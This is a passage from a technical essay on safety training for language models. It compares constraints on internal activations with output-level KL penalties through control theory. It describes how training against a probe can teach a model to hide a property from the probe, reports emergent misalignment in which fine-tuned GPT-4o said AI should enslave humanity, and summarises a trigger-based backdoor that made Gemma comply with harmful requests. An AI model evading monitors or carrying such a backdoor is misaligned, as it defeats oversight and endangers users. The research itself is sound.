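# Constraining Internal States versus Constraining Outputs in Training for Safe Behavior

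## What does it mean to constrain a system's state rather than its output?

Control theory is the mathematics of making a system behave as intended by acting on its inputs. Some of the limits engineers work under apply to a system's output, such as the temperature of the steam leaving a boiler, and others apply to its state, the internal variables that determine what the system does next. Developers training a language model to behave safely have a similar choice. They can penalize the model's output, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and the resulting text, or they can act on its activations, the numbers inside the network from which it computes those probabilities.

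Control theory's definitions apply fairly well to language models, but its theorems apply only under certain conditions. Training also has one feature with no counterpart in a boiler.

### The state-space model

Control theorists describe a system with two equations. In a review of safe robot learning, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the first one in discrete time, where k counts the steps:

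x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x is the state, u is the input that a controller chooses, and w is noise. The rule f may differ from one step to the next. The second equation gives the output y, which is what an observer can measure:

y(k) = g(x(k), u(k))

A system's state contains all the information about its past that is relevant to its future. Someone who knows the current state x and all later inputs and noise can compute the system's future behavior.

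The difference matters in a power-station boiler. *On-line Optimization of Drum Boiler Startup* (Franke, Rode and Krüger, 2003) models a thick-walled steel drum in which water turns to steam. The operator controls the heat from the furnace and the position of a valve at the steam outlet, and wants steam at a set pressure and flow as soon as possible. But fast heating creates temperature differences within the wall, and the resulting stress can fatigue or even destroy the metal. The model treats stress as proportional to how fast the metal's temperature changes, and the stress limit is equivalent to a change of 10 degrees a minute in either direction.

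In the first simulation, the heat rose steadily over 45 minutes with the valve open. The boiler started up in about that time, but the wall stress exceeded its limit. In the second, an optimizer chose both the heat and the valve opening, subject to the stress limit. Start-up took less than 30 minutes, and the stress stayed close to its permitted maximum nearly throughout. Both runs would have passed a test of only whether the boiler ended up delivering steam.

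If the steam's temperature is the output and the wall stress is part of the state, an output constraint limits the temperature and a state constraint limits the stress. The line between them is partly a modeling choice. Franke and colleagues list stress among their model's outputs, and their state variables are the volume of liquid, the pressure and a variable inside the water-level controller. A year later, *Optimization of boiler start-up using a nonlinear boiler model and hard constraints*, by the same three engineers (Krüger, Franke and Rode, 2004), described the limits in a related boiler model as constraints on "inputs and states". The distinction that matters here is between limits on what the system's user receives and limits on what produces it inside the system. How much the first kind of limit reveals about the inside depends on observability and zero dynamics, which the next section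 covers.

### Hard constraints and penalties

Constraints also vary in strength. Brunke and colleagues write a constraint as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0 and distinguish three levels. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint permits an excess ε above the limit but adds a penalty to the objective that is zero only when ε is zero, which discourages violations without ruling them out.

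Engineers often replace hard constraints with penalties because hard constraints can leave a controller with no command to send. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) discusses model predictive control, in which the controller solves a small optimization problem at every step to find its next command. If a disturbance pushes the system into a state from which no command satisfies the hard constraints, the problem has no solution. With penalties, the problem always has a solution, although that solution may break the limit.

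*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a cruder kind of penalty that deep learning relies on heavily. Suppose a developer wants to minimize a task loss f while keeping some quantity g at or below a level ε. The usual practice is to minimize f + c·g instead, with a fixed coefficient c. Because this formula omits ε, the developer sets the trade-off between f and g but doesn't directly control the level g reaches.

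Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the solution to the constrained problem. Their example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. Now replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize cos x + c·sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the constraint holds, but cos x has its worst possible value. If c is 1, the two endpoints tie.

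Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several training runs. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, a search for the coefficient that would leave a network half as dense took seven full runs. They prefer to let the coefficient change during training, rising while the constraint is violated and falling when it is met with room to spare. On the cosine problem, this method finds the right answer if a well-damped PI controller updates the coefficient. A PI controller, which also holds the water level in the boiler model, corrects in proportion to the present error and the accumulated past error. Most penalties in language model training, however, have fixed coefficients, which are only a weak commitment to meeting a constraint.

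### A language model as a system

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, write each layer as two additions. If Z holds the vectors for all positions, and we leave out a rescaling step called normalization, then

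Z′ = Z(k) + A(Z(k))

Z(k+1) = Z′ + R(Z′)

The term A is attention, which moves information between token positions, and R is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Because every layer adds to the vector it receives, researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. *Talking Heads* found that models represent features in small subspaces of this stream, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces.

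After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(q(i)) / Σ exp(q(j))

where q(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule picks a token, usually by sampling. The program appends it to the text, and the process starts again on the longer sequence. The model's output at one step therefore becomes part of its input at the next.

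This gives two candidates for "time", and the choice affects what counts as the state. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path across generated tokens horizontal and the path through the layers vertical. For steps across tokens, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, take the state to be the window of recent tokens, since the fixed network recomputes everything else from it. They call the activations a "mental state" to distinguish them from this state. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) also treats the token sequence as the state, and notes that, unlike in classical systems, tokens are discrete and the state grows with every step. If time runs from layer to layer, the activations are the state in the textbook sense, since each layer computes the next set from the present one.

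The second usage is the useful one for safety training, so "state" here means the activations, and "output" means the token probabilities and the text. For example, requiring some token's probability to stay below 1 percent constrains the output, while requiring the residual stream at layer 20 to stay out of some region constrains the state.

Drawing such a region requires knowing what the activations represent, and researchers commonly use two tools to find out. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of many directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Each coordinate of the rewritten vector is called an SAE latent, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

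Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a vector to the residual stream. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, used probes and steering to impose a hard constraint on the model's state. They trained a probe for toxic language at each layer and set a limit on the probability of toxicity that the probe could assign to an activation. When an activation x exceeds the limit, their method adds the shortest vector θ that brings x + θ back to the limit; otherwise it adds nothing. A formula gives θ, so the method needs no further training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

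### Generation and training are two different systems

Weights are the adjustable numbers that define what each layer computes. Training changes them, whereas Cheng and colleagues' method keeps them fixed and uses a controller that acts on one piece of text at a time. The two systems are easy to confuse because both involve a model, an objective and something that steers.

| | Generation | Training |
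|---|---|---|
| What changes | Tokens and activations | Weights, and through them the activations that any text produces |
| What stays fixed | Weights | Architecture and, usually, the objective |
| One step | One layer or one token | One update of the weights |
| Controller | A steering rule, if there is one | Gradient descent |

Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter a loss J, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers J:

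W(q+1) = W(q) − η · ∂J/∂W

Here q counts updates and η sets the step size. Adding a penalty to J changes the direction of every later step but doesn't forbid any particular set of weights.

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. When the reward comes from a second model trained on human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

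Either method can carry a model further from its starting point than the developers wanted. A common remedy is to keep a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, and to penalize the trained model for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the trained model's probabilities p and the reference model's probabilities r, it is

KL(p‖r) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i) / r(i))

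The KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The formula uses only probabilities, so a KL penalty is an output-level regularizer.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes and found harmful behavior unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent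 of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and it has become a natural test case for constraints on both internal states and outputs.

Control vocabulary is already common in writing about training, but authors apply it to different things. An open-loop controller follows a plan fixed in advance, while a closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call training "open-loop control design" because it fixes every layer's weights beforehand, and the finished model applies them whatever the activations are. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which people's judgments supply the feedback signal and the learning algorithm acts as a controller that corrects the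 model. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, likens ordinary training to an open-loop system and proposes to close the loop.

These descriptions are compatible. Gradient descent does receive feedback at every step, but that feedback is about the loss, which normally depends on outputs alone. Goodfire objects that developers can't see what the model is learning internally until they evaluate it afterwards. The essay gives the example of a text in which arithmetic problems are solved in pirate slang. Training on many such texts teaches the model both arithmetic and pirate slang, and Goodfire wants to identify both in the update itself and keep only the arithmetic.

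### The plant that changes around the sensor

Engineers call the system under control the plant. When the plant is a boiler, a stress gauge on the drum wall keeps measuring stress however the operator runs the furnace. A probe on a model's activations may not keep measuring the same thing during training, because the updates change both the layers that produce the activations and the layers that read them.

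A model's internal states can change without changing its outputs. Suppose training rotated every vector that the model writes into the residual stream and applied the opposite rotation wherever a layer reads from it. Leaving normalization aside again, every layer would receive the same numbers as before, so the logits would be identical and the KL divergence from the old model would be zero. But a probe from before the change would still read along its old direction, and its readings could be meaningless. Although there is no reason to expect gradient descent to make exactly this change, an objective defined on outputs does not tie a given internal coordinate to a given meaning.

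A boiler corrodes and collects scale, but these changes aren't selected for lowering the reading on its gauge. Once a probe's reading is part of the loss, gradient descent does select for changes that lower it. It can lower the penalty by removing the property the probe was built to detect, or by altering the activations so that the probe no longer detects that property. Goodfire acknowledges that naive versions of training against a probe lead to the second outcome. It also reports modified versions that have held up in its experiments. Researchers disagree about whether to use such signals in training at all.

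The problem arises during training. The weights are fixed during generation, so the probe keeps measuring the same computation, and the boiler analogy fits best there. For systems that change, control theory offers adaptive control, which re-estimates unknown quantities as the system runs. Brunke and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing the mathematical form of the uncertainty in advance. For example, an engineer may not know the mass of a robot's payload but does know how mass enters the equations of motion. No such equation is available for how the meaning of an activation shifts during training, and Goodfire lists that drift among the hardest unsolved problems in its own program.

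## If the output stays within bounds, does the state?

A bounded output does not generally guarantee a bounded state. A controller can hold a system's output perfectly steady while part of its state grows without limit, and two neural networks can produce nearly identical outputs from very different activations. For linear systems, control theorists know exactly when a steady output rules out a growing state. The corresponding results for neural networks are recent and cover only the last layer.

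### Inferring the state from the output

A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can work out its state from the record of its inputs and outputs. A linear system can be written as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with output y(k) = Cx(k), where A, B and C are matrices and the state x has n entries. It is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹, has rank n, which means that every direction in the state eventually affects the output.

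Detectability is weaker. It allows part of the state to stay hidden, provided that the hidden part dies away while the input and output are both zero. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives an equivalent condition for linear systems, which is a bound on the size of the state:

|x(t)| ≤ β(t)·|x(0)| + γ₁·max|u| + γ₂·max|y|

Here β(t) falls to zero over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the maxima cover the period from the start to time t. If the inputs and outputs have stayed small, the state must also be small once the effect of the initial state has faded.

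For nonlinear systems, increasing functions that start at zero replace the constants. Sontag reports that a system satisfies this nonlinear version exactly when it has a "norm-estimator", a second system that computes an upper bound on the size of the state from the logged inputs and outputs.

Observability and detectability both rely on a record of the input. Sontag and Wang (1997), in *Output-to-State Stability and Detectability of Nonlinear Systems*, studied output-to-state stability, in which the output alone bounds the state:

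|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|y|)

An output constraint needs this property if it is to limit the state by itself. Many well-behaved systems lack it.

### A steady output and a growing state

Consider a system with two state variables:

x1(k+1) = x2(k) + u(k)

x2(k+1) = 0.5·x2(k) − u(k)

y(k) = x1(k)

Left alone, with u = 0, x2 halves at every step and x1 follows it to zero. Now suppose that x1 starts at 0 and x2 at 0.1, and that a controller must keep y at exactly zero. Only u = −x2 does this, and substituting it into the second equation gives

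x2(k+1) = 0.5·x2(k) + x2(k) = 1.5·x2(k)

So x2 grows by half at every step. It reaches about 5.8 after ten steps and about 333 after twenty, and the output is zero throughout.

This happens because the immediate effect of u on y is the opposite of its lasting effect. If the system starts at rest and u stays at 1, y first rises to 1, then falls through zero and settles at −1. A controller that uses u to cancel a disturbance in y therefore creates a larger one at the next step, which it must also cancel.

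The sensor and actuator do not cause the problem. The system is observable because C = (1, 0) and CA = (0, 1) give the stack rank 2. It is also controllable because B = (1, −1) and AB = (−1, −0.5) point in different directions. This means that a suitable series of inputs can bring the state to any chosen value.

A little algebra gives the hidden variable from the record:

x2(k) = 0.5·y(k) − 1.5·u(k−1)

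With y at zero, all the information about x2 is in the input u. The record of y alone would look the same if the system were at rest, but anyone who also logs u sees it go from −0.1 to −5.8 and can compute x2 exactly. The formula also shows that limiting both y and u would bound the state, since |x2| can't exceed 2 after the first step if |y| and |u| never exceed 1.

Loosening the requirement on y doesn't help much. Suppose y may be anywhere between −1 and 1. The equations give x2(k+1) = 1.5·x2(k) − y(k+1), so once x2 is above 2, it grows at every step for any permitted output.

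In control theory, a system's zero dynamics are how its state changes while the input holds the output at zero. A system is minimum phase if its zero dynamics decay. In the example they grow, so the system is non-minimum phase.

Changing one number reverses the result. Let the second equation be x2(k+1) = 0.5·x2(k) − 0.2·u(k). Holding y at zero now gives x2(k+1) = 0.7·x2(k), so x2 shrinks toward zero. If y merely stays between −1 and 1, |x2| eventually falls to about 0.67 or less. The new number affects only how the input acts on the unmeasured variable. The sensor and the system's behavior without input are the same as before, so no amount of data on y from normal operation, with u = 0, can reveal the change.

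For nonlinear systems, stable zero dynamics are sometimes not enough, partly because real outputs are only close to zero. Liberzon, Morse and Sontag (2000), in *Output-input stability and minimum-phase nonlinear systems*, proposed a stronger condition. They call a system output-input stable if the output and its time derivatives bound both the state and the input, apart from a term that fades with time. For ordinary linear systems with one input and one output, this is equivalent to being minimum phase. Liberzon (2002), in *On the output-input stability property for multivariable nonlinear control systems*, showed that the condition combines a form of detectability with a form of left-invertibility, the ability to work out the input from the output.

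### What the text reveals about a language model

How much an observer can infer about a language model depends on what they can access. Liu and colleagues, who take the state to be the window of recent tokens, proved that an observer who sees only the text can eventually reconstruct the whole state if every step is deterministic. The proof takes only a few lines. Each generated token enters the window and pushes out part of the unknown opening prompt, so after t tokens the observer knows the last t entries, and after a full window they know all of it.

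The argument fails if the input contains text the user can't see, such as a system prompt, the instructions that providers often place before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tested a minimal version of this with 100 different one-token hidden prompts, using sentences from a sentiment dataset as the user's text and always taking the model's most likely next token. Even after 100 tokens, the largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up about 35 percent of the total in GPT-2 and 20 percent in LLaMA-2-7B. Within each group, the activations differed from one hidden prompt to another even though the text was the same.

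They then searched for the user prompt that would best expose such differences. This cut the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1 percent of 1,000 hidden prompts, but some remained indistinguishable. They also proved that a model that feeds continuous vectors back into itself instead of tokens can be built so that the observer learns nothing about its initial state.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B are small, old models, and these observers saw only the top token at each step. A KL penalty compares whole probability distributions, which contain much more information. Still, the experiment shows that activations can differ for a long time without changing any of the output text.

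A developer who has the weights and the full token sequence, including any system prompt, can rerun the computation and read every activation. None of the model's state is therefore hidden from them in the control theorist's sense.

One can also infer the text from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the weights, different prompts give different final vectors at the last token. The result holds if the network consists of smooth functions, its weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and training takes finitely many gradient steps with step sizes below 1. Rounding the weights to low precision or giving two tokens the same embedding can break the guarantee. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions.

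In billions of comparisons across six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two different prompts that produced the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. It works left to right, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations observed there.

So for a fixed model, the activations preserve everything in the text, and the text determines the activations. But recovering a prompt from a vector doesn't show which direction in that vector represents, say, an intention to deceive. In the two-variable system, we know the role of x2 because someone wrote the equations. For a language model, researchers have to infer the coordinates' roles with probes and sparse autoencoders, which make errors.

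### The same outputs from different weights

Those meanings also don't carry over automatically between models, even ones that behave alike, as the rotated residual stream showed. Similarly, in a linear system we could replace x1 and x2 with two independent mixtures of them and adjust A, B and C so that the outputs stay the same. If two linear systems are controllable and observable and have the same input-output behavior, they differ only by an invertible linear map of the state.

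Something similar holds for the last layer of a language model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

p(i | s) ∝ exp(f(s)·g(i))

where f(s) is the final vector that the network computes for a text s, and g(i) is the output layer's vector for token i. Suppose two such models, with vectors of the same length, assign the same probability to every token after every text. By an earlier theorem that they build on, f(s) = A·f′(s) for a single invertible matrix A. A linear probe that works on one model can then be converted into a probe for the other, although it will generally point in a different direction.

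The theorem assumes diversity, which means that the final vectors and the token vectors, each measured from a reference point, both span the whole space. This requires more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets that requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

In practice, two trained models never match exactly, and the conclusion can fail for models that are only close, if closeness is measured by KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues proved that for any positive ε, there are two models whose KL divergence is below ε but whose final vectors are not related by any linear map.

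Their construction gives all the token vectors the same length ρ and has each input's final vector point mostly towards its correct token. In a second model, the directions are shuffled among the tokens, and the inputs move with their tokens. Each input keeps the same angle to its own token's vector but has different neighbors. As ρ increases, both models put nearly all their probability on the correct token, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero while the final vectors stay where they were. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed at or below 0.001.

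KL divergence misses such changes because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose a reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.999, 0.000999 and 0.000001, and a trained model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.007 nats, but two logits have each moved by about 6.9. A model's final vector depends on all its logits, including those of tokens it almost never produces.

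The evidence from trained networks is weaker than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose final vectors had only two dimensions. Two runs reached similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships while the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The linear similarity between the two runs was 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1 nats, so they show that equally good models can have different internals, but not what happens at very small divergences. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that size may help.

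The same paper defines another measure of closeness that does give a guarantee, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and tokens. It proves that if two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1 on the paper's scale, so for a model with 4,096 dimensions the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012.

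A simpler measure appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They shift each model's logits so that they average zero, and take the root-mean-square distance between the two sets. If this distance is small enough, the final vectors are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token has a probability of at least τ:

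(logit distance)² ≤ (4·ln(τ)² / τ) · KL

But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 234,000.

Their most striking experiment used synthetic images of birds. They trained a "teacher" network to recognize both a bird's class and an attribute such as crest color, then trained "student" networks to reproduce only the teacher's class probabilities or logits. The results below show the students' accuracy on the bird's class and the accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute on the students' final vectors. Random guesses would get the attribute right about 3 percent of the time.

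| Network | Accuracy on the class | Probe accuracy on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits | 92% | 72–75% |

Judged by its outputs, the KL student performed slightly better than the teacher, but it lost almost all of the linearly readable information about the attribute. Some of that loss may be due to less successful training, since the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet run the experiment on language models, and they note that other researchers find linearly similar representations after ordinary training, perhaps because of how early learning proceeds.

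Fine-tuning also differs from this experiment because a fine-tuned language model starts as an exact copy of the reference model, whereas the students didn't start from the teacher's weights. The fine-tuned model is therefore less likely to reorganize its internal features completely. But if those features stay in place, the KL penalty may be only a small part of the reason. No theorem of this kind covers a probe in the middle of the network, since extending the results to earlier layers is an open problem.

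These hidden changes are only loosely analogous to zero dynamics. In the two-variable system, holding y at zero forces x2 to grow, whereas holding a model's outputs near those of the reference only permits its activations to change. Whether they do depends on what else the training rewards. Developers can record every weight update, just as one can log the system's input, but they have no equivalent of the formula for x2 to work out from this record what the model now represents.

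### Does a bounded state bound the output?

In the two-variable system it does, since y is simply x1. If |x1| stays below 0.1, so does |y|. If the sensor reported 100·x1 instead, the same limit on the state would allow outputs of up to 10. More generally, suppose the output is y = g(x) and there is a constant L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

for all states x and x′. Then a state within a distance d of some reference state gives an output within L·d of the reference output. L measures how steep the map is, and if it is very large, the guarantee is useless.

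For the last layer of a language model, this works well. The map from the final vector to the logits is linear, so a small change in the vector makes a limited change in the logits. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most half the squared logit distance, so the probabilities can't move far either. A change made at an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, which may amplify it, and useful numerical bounds are harder to get. Even a tiny change in the activations can change the text abruptly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order and alter everything that follows.

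The map from state to output must also stay fixed, but training changes it. A penalty might keep the activations at layer 20 unchanged while gradient descent changes layers 21 and above, so that the same activations produce different text. A limit on activations therefore bounds the output only if the developer freezes the later layers or limits how much they change.

Finally, the limit has to apply to the whole state. A probe typically measures one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the state can still vary in other directions when the probe's reading is bounded.

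## How do output-level regularizers work?

The most common output-level regularizer is the KL penalty against a frozen reference model. Its mathematics is simple enough that we can work out what training optimizes for and how much a small divergence limits the model's behavior.

### The penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the penalty competes with a reward. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives response y, r(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and R(y) the reward. In this notation, the objective that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe is

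J(p) = Σ p(y)·R(y) − β·KL(p‖r)

The sum is over all possible responses, and training adjusts the model to maximize J. The first term is the average reward, and β is the amount subtracted from J for each nat of divergence.

We can find the best p exactly, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof. Define a new distribution

p*(y) = r(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of r(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β·ln(p*(y)/r(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

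J(p) = β·ln Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. It consists of the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

At this optimum, the odds of one response over another are their odds under the reference model multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the first response's reward minus the second's. Suppose the reference model has a 1 percent chance of giving a response that earns a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

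| β | Probability of a rewarded response | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The optimum approaches the reference model as β grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any β. But a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a reference language model makes bad responses improbable without ruling them out.

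*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the formula as a generalized form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) in place of the likelihood. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, uses the same formula to replace the reward with log-probabilities. It then trains directly on human preferences, so the KL penalty is built in.

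The coefficient β doesn't directly set the size of the divergence. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value that kept one model close to its reference may let another move far from it. But for any limit on the divergence that actually restricts the reward, some β gives the constrained solution, unlike in the earlier cosine example, where no coefficient gave the right answer. This is because average reward is linear in the probabilities and KL divergence is convex. The guarantee assumes that training can produce any distribution, but a network can only reach those that its weights can express and that gradient descent can find.

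### Estimating the penalty from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code uses responses the model has just produced to estimate the divergence. The simplest estimate for a response y is ln(p(y)/r(y)), which is correct on average. But Shah and colleagues show that a correct estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient.

Changing the weights affects the average by changing both the log-ratio for any given response and which responses the model produces. If a developer adds the estimate directly to the loss, standard software differentiates only the log-ratio. For this estimate, that gradient averages zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty then doesn't pull the model toward the reference model on average, whatever β is.

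Shah and colleagues tried this when training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Training became unstable at two of the four values of β they tried with Qwen and three of the four with Llama. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, and those runs were stable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, adds a different estimate to the loss. Training with it was stable, but its gradient is also biased, so it doesn't optimize the objective above. The models trained with correct gradients did better on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data.

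Reporting only the penalty coefficient β doesn't show whether the penalty had any effect. Measuring the final model's divergence from the reference model is a better check.

### The supervised version and the direction of the divergence

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example responses, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p for the correct next token. Adding the penalty gives

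L = cross-entropy + λ·KL

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) used this loss with λ = 0.1. The divergence was computed on the fine-tuning examples, with the original model as the reference. At each position, both models are given the example text so far, and the penalty compares their probabilities for the next token. Keeping the reference model available takes little extra memory with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching off the add-on recovers the reference model.

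KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(p‖r) mainly discourages the trained model p from adding behavior that is rare in the reference r, while KL(r‖p) mainly discourages it from losing behavior that the reference has. If the trained model gives a certain kind of response 10 percent of the time and the reference gives it one time in a million, KL(p‖r) is at least 1.06 nats, but KL(r‖p) can be as low as 0.11. If the reference gives it one time in a trillion, the minimum for KL(p‖r) rises to 2.4 nats, and the minimum for KL(r‖p) stays at 0.11. If instead the reference adds a safety warning 10 percent of the time and the trained model never does, KL(p‖r) can be as low as 0.11 nats, but KL(r‖p) is infinite.

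The names for the two directions of KL divergence vary between papers. Shah and colleagues, like most authors on language models, call KL(p‖r) the "reverse" divergence, while *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calls it "forward".

The direction of the KL divergence also changes how strongly a supervised penalty counteracts the data. Suppose that the examples always continue a certain text with the same token, and that training can set the probabilities at that position freely. With KL(r‖p), the optimum is a weighted average of the data and the reference, with weight 1/(1+λ) on the data. At λ = 0.1, the model gives the token a probability of at least about 91 percent, however unlikely it is under the reference. With KL(p‖r), the penalty counteracts the data more strongly as the token becomes rarer under the reference, which protects against rare bad behavior but also makes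 rare good behavior harder to learn.

### Tokens, responses and prompts

A reported KL divergence may refer to one token or to a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

KL of the whole response = average, over the trained model's responses, of the sum of the KL at each token

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves a related result for clipping, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to keep each token's probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of its value before an update. The resulting limit on the whole-response divergence for that update grows in proportion to the average response length. A small average per token also allows a large change at one token. All 5 nats could come from the first token, which determines whether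 the model refuses or complies.

Adding up Kaczér and colleagues' penalty over tokens doesn't give the divergence of the trained model's own responses, because the penalty uses example responses that the trained model might never write. To measure that divergence, a developer has to sample new responses from the trained model and score them under both models.

All these quantities also depend on the prompt, and developers normally average them over a set of prompts. An average of 0.001 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on a type of prompt that makes up one ten-thousandth of the set. The average does not limit the divergence on prompts outside the set. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that learns from logged histories. If the log contains a history with probability h, the guarantee on the agent's behavior after that history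 weakens in proportion to 1/√h, so it sets no effective limit when h is small enough.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, an open model from Google, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the model complied with 2.0 percent of harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8 percent. With the trigger, it complied with 82.3 percent. They measured compliance and not KL divergence, but measuring KL divergence on prompts without the trigger would have been just as poor a guide to the model's behavior with the trigger.

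Training on some prompts affects a model's responses to others because the same weights produce both. Kaczér and colleagues found that their penalty, computed only on narrow examples of bad advice or insecure code, also reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This wider effect depends on how these networks generalize and doesn't follow from the size of the KL divergence.

### From a divergence to the probability of an event

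When a developer does know the whole-response divergence for a prompt, it limits how much any behavior can change. Take an event that depends on the response, such as the response containing instructions for making a weapon. Let q be its probability under the reference model and p, without brackets, its probability under the trained model. Splitting the KL sum into responses inside and outside the event gives

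KL(p‖r) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p·K₁ + (1−p)·K₂

Here K₁ is the divergence between the two models' choices among responses inside the event, and K₂ is the same for responses outside it. Neither can be negative. So if the whole-response divergence is at most e, then

p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ e

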